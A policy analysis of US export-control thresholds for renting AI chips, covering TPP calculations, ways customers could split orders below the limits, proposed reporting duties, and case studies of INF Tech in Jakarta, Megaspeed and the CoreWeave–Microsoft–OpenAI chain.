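A seller can calculate total processing performance (TPP) from just the type and number of chips, without knowing what the customer runs. In short, TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length of each operation. The full definition is in Technical Note 2 to the export-control entry for advanced chips, according to the January 2026 rule in the Federal Register.

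The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes. Most AI chips can work at several lengths, and the highest result counts. The speed must be the one for ordinary, "dense" calculations. Chipmakers often advertise a higher speed, which the chip reaches only when it can skip zeros in a suitably prepared model. Nvidia calls this feature sparsity and says it doubles the H100's standard performance.

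The University of Tübingen's *H100* page lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity for the SXM version, and half that without it. The calculation is then:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96 chips

A customer can rent at most 757 of these chips without exceeding the limit. A seller that used the advertised speed by mistake would stop at 378. The slower H100, sold as a PCIe card, has about 12,100 TPP, so it takes 992 of them to exceed the limit. A contract that just says "H100" is therefore too vague to determine how many chips the customer can rent.

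Each GPU in Nvidia's later GB200 system has about 40,000 TPP, so the limit is 300 GPUs. The usual rack holds 72. Four full racks have 288 GPUs and 11.5 million TPP, just under the limit, and a fifth would exceed it.

TPP does not measure memory. Nvidia's H200 calculates as fast as the H100, so it has the same TPP, but it has larger and faster memory, and memory often determines how many users a trained model can serve. The January rule, which covers chip sales to China and Macau, sets separate ceilings of 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth. The November limit for data centers uses only TPP, so it suits training better than inference.

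### From chips to kilowatts

An H100 SXM draws up to 700 watts, according to Nvidia's data sheet, so 758 of them draw about 0.53 megawatts. The processors, fans and network cards in complete servers nearly double this, to the 1 megawatt mentioned earlier. The table repeats the calculation for an older chip and a newer one. The power figures are approximate maximums and exclude the building's cooling.

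| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 TPP | Power of the complete servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 4,992 | 2,404 | 2 megawatts |
| H100 SXM (2022) | 15,832 | 758 | 1 megawatt |
| GB200 (2024) | about 40,000 | about 300 | 0.5 megawatts |

The power needed to reach the US limit has roughly halved with each GPU generation. Suppose a legislator had required hosts to report at 1 megawatt when the H100 was new. A tenant with GB200 racks could now install about 22 million TPP, nearly twice the limit, before its host had to report. A tenant that still ran A100s would trigger a report at about half the limit.

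The law could instead state the limit in TPP and have the authority publish the equivalent in kilowatts once a year, based on the most efficient chip on sale. At today's figure of about 500 kilowatts, a host would also report tenants with only 400 H100s. That seems acceptable for a report, which burdens the tenant little, but drawing 500 kilowatts would be a bad reason to cut off a tenant's power.

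The report should depend on the power a tenant contracts for, because a tenant can easily lower the meter reading. Nvidia's data sheet lists the chip's 700-watt power limit as configurable. A tenant could cap each chip at 500 watts and lose some speed, and the host would measure a smaller load. The TPP would stay the same, since it is based on the chip's theoretical peak performance.

### One customer, two resellers

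Suppose a developer rents 600 H100s from each of two resellers whose machines are in the same building. Each contract comes to 9.5 million TPP, well under the limit, but together they come to 19 million. Both resellers may have checked the developer properly and recorded its real name, and the developer may have used two resellers only because neither had 1,200 chips free.

Whether anyone can add up the two contracts depends mostly on whether the resellers have the same supplier.

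| Who would do the adding | Both resellers rent from one operator | The resellers rent from different operators |
|---|---|---|
| Colocation host | Sees one tenant using about 1.5 megawatts, but no customers | Sees two tenants using about 0.8 megawatts each, and perhaps a cable between them |
| Bare-metal lessor (the operator) | Can add them up if it can tell that both accounts serve one developer | Sees only its own 600 chips |
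| Common register | Can add them up if sellers enter their customers' orders | The same |
| Authority | Can add them up if sellers report orders below the limit | The same |

The host is the worst choice despite having both halves of the order under its roof, because it can't tell one developer from fifty.

The operator is a good choice for adding up a customer's use when it supplies both resellers. If the developer controls the servers directly, the draft duties for lessors require the operator to verify the developer, so it will see the same name twice. Matching customers is harder for managed services, where the draft resale contract replaces each customer's name with a permanent identifier. If each reseller makes up its own identifiers, the operator will see the same company as, say, customer 17 at one and customer 4 at the other, with no way to connect them. The authority should therefore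 issue the identifiers for large customers, so that each has the same one everywhere. The operator could then add up a customer's use without learning its name.

When a customer splits capacity between two operators, only a register or an authority can add up the total. With a register, sellers would look up the customer's total before accepting an order, which is quick but lets them see how much business their rivals are doing. If sellers report to the authority instead, it can keep the totals to itself and contact a seller only when a customer exceeds the threshold. It would be simpler for the authority to run both systems.

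Either way, sellers have to report orders well below the limit. If each seller reports only customers above some level, a customer can take up to that level from every seller without being reported. If reporting starts at a quarter of the limit, or 3 million TPP (190 H100s), a customer would need at least five sellers to exceed the limit unnoticed. If it starts at a tenth (76 H100s), the customer would need at least eleven. Each extra seller requires another contract and identity check, and makes it harder to use the chips as one system.

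Only the customer always knows how much capacity it rents in total, so the law should also require customers to declare their other large rentals when they order. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and breaking up a sum to avoid the report is a crime even if the money was obtained legally. A similar offence for computing power would not cover ordinary use of several clouds, because it would require intent to avoid the threshold.

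### The "linked data centers" test

The November rule addresses one kind of splitting, in which chips are spread over several buildings. Its limit applies to a single data center or across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". An operator running 500 H100s in Osaka and 500 in Nagoya as one system would have to count all 1,000.

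A test of this kind is necessary because large clusters no longer fit in one place. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks that join AI clusters across regions. This weakens Heim and colleagues' 2024 point that training needs a single location. But a cluster of 100,000 chips would probably exceed the US limit at each of its sites anyway, so the test matters more for customers with a few hundred chips in each of several places.

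A rule that counts linked sites together works best when one operator runs them all, since that operator built the links and knows what they do. If a developer rents 500 chips from each of two unrelated operators and connects them with its own software, neither operator may know about the other. It's also doubtful whether the developer's software makes the two buildings "linked", because the rule concerns how the facilities are networked. And if a restricted customer rents 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected data centers, it has 7,000 chips, but no site exceeds the limit.

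The test could also be too broad. Many clouds share work among their sites and keep backup copies of data in several of them, so an operator with twenty small sites might have to count them as one.

### Adding up by customer or by site

Suppose the Osaka operator rents 400 H100s to each of three unrelated Chinese companies. None of them has more than 6.4 million TPP, but the site provides a total of 19 million to restricted companies. Does the operator need a licence?

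The explanation that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published with the rule supports both answers. One passage describes computing power going to "an entity" headquartered in a restricted country, while others describe it going to "companies". Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* uses the singular, and Morrison Foerster uses the plural.

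Counting by customer fits the rule's purpose better. BIS wants to keep restricted companies from getting enough computing power to train or run advanced models, and three unrelated companies with 400 chips each can't combine them into one training run. Counting by site is easier for the operator, which only has to know that a customer is restricted, and it stops a company from dividing an order among subsidiaries. A final rule could get most of both advantages by counting together all companies with the same ultimate parent, which operators already have to identify. Until BIS clears this up, a cautious operator will count all its restricted customers at each site together.

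The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced and has now rescinded, applied a size threshold to each recipient. Its exception for small shipments allowed any one final recipient up to 26,900,000 TPP per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). Splitting an order among several sellers wouldn't have raised the recipient's allowance, but each seller would have needed a way to learn about the others' shipments. Because the limit reset each calendar year, a recipient could also have taken a full allowance in December and another in January.

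### A limit of 16 chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt work toward superintelligent AI, published a draft treaty in 2025 with a much lower limit. It would require monitoring for groups of connected chips that exceed the equivalent of 16 H100s, which is about 253,000 TPP, or one forty-seventh of the US limit. Two ordinary eight-chip servers reach this limit, as do seven GPUs in a GB200 rack.

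A low limit makes splitting impractical. A developer who wanted 758 H100s in unmonitored groups of 16 would need 48 unconnected groups.

A lower limit would cover many more companies. Nobody has a reliable count of small providers, but the general pattern of company sizes allows a rough estimate. Robert Axtell found in *Zipf Distribution of U.S. Firm Sizes* (2001) that doubling a size threshold roughly halves the number of companies above it. If providers of AI chips follow the same pattern, a limit 47 times lower would cover about 47 times as many. If 100 providers were above the US limit, a round number chosen for illustration, about 4,700 would be above the lower one. Renting out chips has large economies of scale, so small providers are probably scarcer than this pattern implies. If the number grew only with the square root of the reduction, the total would be about 700. These figures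 leave out universities, hospitals and companies that own a few servers for their own use, which the draft treaty would also cover.

Checks would also cost far more in proportion to a small sale than to a large one. At the earlier price of $7.19 per chip per hour, renting eight Nvidia B300 chips, which together exceed the draft treaty's limit, costs about $1,380 a day. A $500 check would add 36% to the price of a one-day rental, but about 0.03% to the price of renting 300 of the chips for 30 days.

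Hosts could hardly help enforce a limit of 16 chips. Two H100 servers, which hold that many, draw about 20 kilowatts, no more than a few cabinets of ordinary business computers, so a host would have to rely on what its tenants declared. Such a low limit makes sense for a treaty meant to stop nearly all large-scale AI development, with inspectors to enforce it. If a law is meant only to identify the largest users, keeping the licence limit high and having sellers report orders that reach a tenth of it would be better.

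### Many chips briefly, or few for months

TPP is a rate, so it doesn't reflect how long the customer has the chips. A developer that rents 7,500 H100s for an hour to test its software has ten times the US limit, but can perform at most about 2.7 × 10^22 operations at 16-bit precision. Another developer could stay under the limit with 757 chips and reach 10^25 operations in about 13 months if the chips average 40% of their peak speed, which is realistic for training. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as posing a systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise.

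Few leading developers would wait 13 months for a model that competitors could train in weeks. But a developer that wants to avoid attention may be more patient, and it can shorten the wait by dividing the work among several sellers.

A law can cover both cases with a second limit on total use, in TPP multiplied by hours. For example, it could allow the equivalent of 90 days at the full rate within any period of 180 days:

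12,000,000 TPP × 2,160 hours = 25.9 billion TPP-hours

A customer with 600 H100s would reach this total after about 114 days, and one with 7,500 would reach it after about nine days. The hour-long test would use less than 1% of it, so the law could exempt very short rentals from the first limit and still cover anyone who repeated them often enough to reach the total. Sellers already have the necessary figures because they bill per chip per hour.

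The 180 days should be a moving period that ends on the current day. With fixed half-years, a developer could start a run in April and finish it in September without reaching the total in either half. A moving period also spares small, steady users. A company that runs a chatbot on 100 H100s would eventually exceed any lifetime total, but it reaches only about a quarter of the 180-day total.

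## Testing the division of duties on reported cases

Two reported chains in Southeast Asia and the CoreWeave chain in the United States are useful tests of these rules. In one of the Asian chains, a Shanghai startup rented Nvidia chips in Jakarta, and nobody has shown that it broke the law. In the other, US authorities suspect that a Singaporean cloud company diverted chips to China. The company says it complies with US export controls.

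### INF Tech's chips in Jakarta

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal traced 32 racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips from California to Indonesia. According to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*, Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a Silicon Valley server maker, which sold the racks for about $100 million to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company. Indosat reportedly bought them after securing INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, as a customer. The reported total of about 2,300 chips is consistent with 32 racks of 72 chips each.

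A company in Jakarta operated the chips and INF Tech used them remotely, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. INF Tech develops AI for finance and health. Only the computing power reached China, though PC Gamer describes the chips themselves as having made their way there. Lawyers considered the arrangement legal.

The compute chain is very short. Nvidia and Aivres sold machines, not computing power, so only Indosat and INF Tech belong to it. But the two American companies could still have asked questions:

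- Nvidia knew its direct buyer. It could also have found out that Inspur, a Chinese company on the US trade blacklist since 2023, owned a third of Aivres's parent company. Nvidia needed no export licence for a sale inside the United States.
- Aivres knew that a telecoms company wanted 32 racks, and could have asked who would use them. It apparently needed no licence to ship them to an Indonesian company in 2025, unless it knew of a prohibited use such as weapons development.
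- Indosat knew its customer before it bought the chips. The US export rules did not bar it from giving a Chinese company remote access, as Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.
- INF Tech knew what it would run on the chips, but had no duty to tell the US government.

Inspur's stake probably made no legal difference. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its blacklist to any company at least 50% owned by listed companies. A significant minority stake became a warning sign that obliges exporters to investigate further, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026). A one-third stake counts as one. But the rule was in force for only about six weeks before BIS (2025) suspended it until 9 November 2026. It also concerned who owned the companies in a sale, so it would not have stopped Indosat from renting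 to INF Tech.

On the public evidence, nothing in this chain was unlawful at the time. The best contrary argument rests on the November 2026 export rule, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that exporters already needed a licence to ship advanced chips "for entities headquartered in" a restricted country. If Indosat bought the racks to serve INF Tech, one could argue that Aivres had shipped them "for" INF Tech. This would strain the wording, since INF Tech never received a chip, and BIS had published its view that remote computing was outside the rules.

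### What each rule would have changed for INF Tech

All four allocation rules would have given Indosat the duty to check INF Tech. Indosat sold to INF Tech directly, no other seller was closer to it, and Indosat controlled the hardware. Joint liability would also have given any landlord a reason to ask about the user.

Indosat would probably have passed the test under every rule, because it already knew who its customer was. But in 2025 no US rule required it to turn away a Shanghai company. No division of due-diligence duties could have closed that gap in the law on who could rent the chips.

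The division would have mattered if INF Tech had used a reseller. Suppose a Singaporean company had rented the 32 racks and sublet them to INF Tech. Under the direct-customer rule, Indosat would have checked only the Singaporean company. Under the look-through rule, Indosat would have had to ask who would use the 2,304 chips, and a truthful reseller would have named INF Tech.

Under the November 2026 rule, Indosat and its suppliers would have had to refuse this deal without a licence. At about 40,000 TPP per chip, the racks have 92 million TPP, nearly eight times the limit. Aivres would have needed a licence before shipping if it knew about INF Tech, and it would probably have found out by asking Indosat. It would have needed one to ship to Indonesia in any case, because Indosat isn't headquartered in the United States. If INF Tech had signed up after delivery, Indosat would have had to apply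 for a licence. The rule is unclear about whether the owner or the operator must apply, but Indosat would have been both.

If INF Tech still rents the racks, Indosat needs a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. Indosat also has reason to worry about future export restrictions, because it is still expanding. In August 2026 Indosat and the Indonesian company Arsari Group launched a service that rents out Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, according to Investortrust's *Indosat and Arsari Group Launch AI Digital Highway* (2026).

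Four racks stay just under the limit for a site, so INF Tech could still obtain all 2,304 chips from eight unconnected data centers with four racks each. The chips would be much less useful for training one large model, but they could serve a finished one. INF Tech's involvement wouldn't require the suppliers to get a licence, but they would still need one if the sites were in Indonesia or another of the five higher-risk countries.

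### What officials have established about Megaspeed

US authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed, a GPU cloud based in Singapore, diverted AI chips to China. In June 2025, American and Singaporean officials inspected the company in person and interviewed its former chief executive, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that the US Commerce and Justice Departments published these details in mid-November 2026.

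US authorities also say that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, the month of the inspection. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. The company now needs the department's approval to obtain American exports, and the department will probably refuse.

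None of this is a finding that Megaspeed broke the law. The Commerce Department can list a company if it has reasonable cause to believe that the company threatens US security or foreign policy interests, a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said on 24 November that Singapore had investigated the former chief executive and released her because it found no basis for prosecution. Singapore is still examining whether Megaspeed broke Singaporean law, a separate question from whether it broke American export rules.

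Megaspeed said on 12 November that it had cooperated with US inspections. It has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs and verify its export compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). It also welcomed "appropriate scrutiny", according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express, *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* covers this audit alongside charges over 917 smuggled servers, but those charges are against an individual.

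The case involves two separate suspicions. The first is that chips physically went to China. Shipping them there without a licence was unlawful in 2024, as it is now. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (2025), a data center that knowingly bought chips shipped this way would also have broken the law, even if it was outside the United States. The second suspicion is that Megaspeed rented chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies, which on its own would have been as lawful as INF Tech's arrangement.

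Megaspeed's suppliers, landlords and customers would each have known different things. Nvidia knew how much Megaspeed ordered, whether directly or through server makers. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, relays reports of $12 billion in deals between the two companies. At the roughly $43,000 per chip that Indosat reportedly paid, that would buy about 276,000 chips, compared with the 250,000 CoreWeave had in early 2025. The comparison is rough, because some of the deals may never have led to deliveries and older chips cost less. But even without a customer list, a supplier can notice that a little-known company wants as many chips as one of the largest GPU clouds has, and ask where it will put them.

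A landlord would have known how much power Megaspeed used and seen some of the equipment come and go, but it had no general duty to ask about Megaspeed's customers. Megaspeed should have known where its chips were and who rented them. It had to get a licence before moving any chips to China, but no US rule required it to run a customer identification program.

### What each rule would have changed for Megaspeed

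Three of the four rules would have made Megaspeed responsible for checking the users of its own chips, while the fourth, joint liability, would have made others share that responsibility. Megaspeed was the right company to hold this duty if it was honest, but if it was not, the rules would have relied on the suspect to report itself. Under the direct-customer rule, each landlord would also have had to examine Megaspeed as a tenant, but a registered company with an office and real employees would pass that check easily.

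Joint liability would have given the landlords a stronger reason to ask questions. They might have demanded Megaspeed's customer list but would have had no way to verify it. They could more easily have noticed that servers had left the building, if the law had required them to check.

Customer checks can't find missing chips, because those chips have no customer on the books. The draft duties for owners and hosts would help more, since they produce two separate records. Suppose an owner lists 8,000 H100s at one site. With their servers, the chips would draw about 10.5 megawatts. If the host reports a contract for only 4 megawatts, the site can run about 3,000 of them at full power. The authority should then ask where the other 5,000 are. They may be in boxes waiting for a larger hall, and an inspector could check this in a day or two by comparing serial numbers.

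The November 2026 rule would require a licence to ship chips to Megaspeed in Singapore, whoever its customers were. Megaspeed would also need a licence to serve Chinese companies above the size limit. The rule still relies on Megaspeed to tell the truth about its customers and the location of its chips. The blacklisting mainly affects new equipment, so it does not by itself shut down servers the company already has.

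The listing also came 17 months after the inspection. Nvidia's refusal took effect much sooner, but it bound only Nvidia. The New York Times reported the US investigation in October 2025, but a news report doesn't bind anyone. Until the listing, other chip sellers could deal with Megaspeed without the special approval they now need. A confidential warning to registered suppliers in June 2025 would have reached them before the news did, though officials would have had to let Megaspeed respond to the suspicion.

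### Duplicate checks in the CoreWeave chain

The chain from Core Scientific through CoreWeave and Microsoft to OpenAI involves large, well-known companies doing legitimate business. Checks on them will find little, so this chain is a good measure of the burden each rule imposes when nothing is wrong.

For this count, a check means one company examining another's identity, ownership and purpose. A duplicate is any further check of the same company for the same capacity. The count assumes OpenAI uses capacity that Microsoft rents from CoreWeave.

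Under the direct-customer rule, Core Scientific checks CoreWeave, CoreWeave checks Microsoft, and Microsoft checks OpenAI. None of these three checks duplicates another. If only the last seller has a duty, Microsoft makes the only check. Under the look-through rule, CoreWeave checks both Microsoft and OpenAI.

Joint liability doesn't prescribe any checks, but a cautious company would examine everyone after it in the chain. Core Scientific would then check three companies, CoreWeave two and Microsoft one. Three of these six checks are duplicates. The total grows quickly with the length of the chain. If n companies have someone to check:

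direct-customer checks = n

checks under joint liability = n × (n + 1) ÷ 2

With five such companies, the direct-customer rule requires five checks and joint liability leads to 15, of which ten are duplicates.

OpenAI also has a direct contract with CoreWeave, so CoreWeave and Microsoft would each have to check OpenAI under both the direct-customer and last-seller rules. Under the look-through rule, CoreWeave could use one file for both contracts. It could also add up OpenAI's use of its chips through both routes, which Microsoft couldn't do. But Microsoft would have to tell CoreWeave, a competitor, which of Microsoft's customers used the chips.

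The November 2026 rule requires no check at Core Scientific's sites because they are in the United States. If the same chain ran through a data center in Jakarta, CoreWeave would have to examine Microsoft and at least ask about OpenAI. But because CoreWeave is headquartered in the United States, its supplier could avoid the special licence requirement for Indonesia by filing reports, which Indosat's supplier could not do. The exemption would not let CoreWeave rent the same 32 racks to INF Tech, because the limit on service to Chinese companies also applies to American operators abroad.

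The table puts the three chains together. The CoreWeave column leaves out OpenAI's direct contract.

| Rule | INF Tech | Megaspeed | CoreWeave chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company checks its direct customer | Indosat asks INF Tech. Gap: it has no legal reason to refuse, and a reseller could hide the user | Megaspeed asks its customers and its landlords ask Megaspeed. Gap: nobody tests Megaspeed's records | 3 checks, no duplicates |
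| The last seller does everything | Indosat asks. Gap: no legal reason to refuse | Megaspeed asks. Gap: it would have to report itself | 1 check, no duplicates |
| The hardware's operator looks through | Indosat asks, even if there is a reseller. Gap: no legal reason to refuse | Megaspeed asks. Gap: it would have to report itself | 2 checks, no duplicates |
| All companies are jointly liable | Indosat and any landlord ask. Gap: no legal reason to refuse | Landlords also ask. Gap: they can't verify the answers | Up to 6 checks, 3 of them duplicates |
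| November 2026 export rule | Aivres asks before shipping, and Indosat if the use changes later. Each refuses or gets a licence. Gap: use split among sites below the limit | Suppliers need a licence, and so does Megaspeed to serve Chinese companies above the limit. Gap: false records and chips that move secretly | None at the US sites; about 2 if the site were abroad |

The look-through rule works best overall. It would have revealed INF Tech as the customer behind the reseller, provided the reseller told the truth, and it requires only two checks in the CoreWeave chain. But it needs a law that specifies which customers to refuse, and an outside check on the operator. Joint liability is the most burdensome option. It would have helped in the Megaspeed case only if the landlords had information that the draft duties could obtain more directly.

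### Signs that a division is failing

A division of duties can look complete on paper and still fail, so an authority should watch for certificates that nobody tests. Under the January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires the company applying for an export licence to certify the recipient's customer checks. The applicant must also list remote users that are in, or have an ultimate parent in, any of eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran. Officials can compare the names on this list with the recipient's bills. If they don't, they are relying on the recipient's word.

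A seller that has certified thousands of customers and never refused one may have honest customers or may not be looking. The authority can find out by placing orders under false identities. If a seller's checks really catch 60% of false customers, it should stop about six of ten such orders, and the chance that it accepts all ten is about 1 in 10,000:

0.4^10 ≈ 0.0001

A company's audit of itself raises a similar problem. Megaspeed's census could be accurate, but Megaspeed chose the law firm. The census would be more convincing if the law firm gave the serial numbers to officials and let them pick the sites to inspect. The chip-equipment maker Applied Materials accepted stricter terms in February 2026, when it paid $252 million for illegally exporting equipment to China through its Korean subsidiary. It must audit its export compliance several times and submit annual certifications to BIS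 in connection with the audits.

Refusals are harder to interpret, because a rise may mean that sellers have begun to check properly or that customers are moving to sellers that don't check. The authority can tell the difference only if sellers report the customers they refuse, using the same permanent identifier for each customer. It could then see how many obtain computing power elsewhere within, say, 90 days. Some of these customers will have corrected an honest mistake, but if most went to the same two small resellers, the authority should inspect those resellers.

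The authority won't see customers that move to unregistered sellers or to another country. It would have to look for indirect signs, such as large chip deliveries to a country where few companies report any customers. Under the November rule, the Commerce Department plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It may respond with import restrictions, stricter export rules or blacklisting of the companies involved. These measures would also hurt honest cloud companies there, so the department needs better evidence than a sudden rise in imports.

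The easiest sign to notice is a layer that reports nothing. Suppose chip owners list equipment at 40 large sites, but no colocation host reports a large new load in a year. The owners could all have their own buildings, or the power threshold could be too high. More likely, the hosts don't know about the duty or assume that the operators are reporting for them. The authority can find out which explanation is right by calling five of the sites.

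Companies have some reason to report their own violations. The German manufacturer Bosch disclosed that it had shipped about $72 million of products to Huawei and its affiliates without the required licences, and in June 2026 it agreed to pay BIS a penalty of half that value. Applied Materials paid twice the value of its shipments, the legal maximum. The cases differ in other ways, so disclosure may explain only part of the difference in penalties. But if no cloud operator or reseller discloses a mistake in several years, the authority should doubt that they are finding their mistakes.

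The export rule's 17 February 2027 deadline for existing services will be an early test. If BIS receives applications only from operators, the owners may have agreed to leave the work to them. If a site keeps serving a Chinese company above the limit and nobody has applied, BIS should ask the owner and the operator which of them was supposed to apply.
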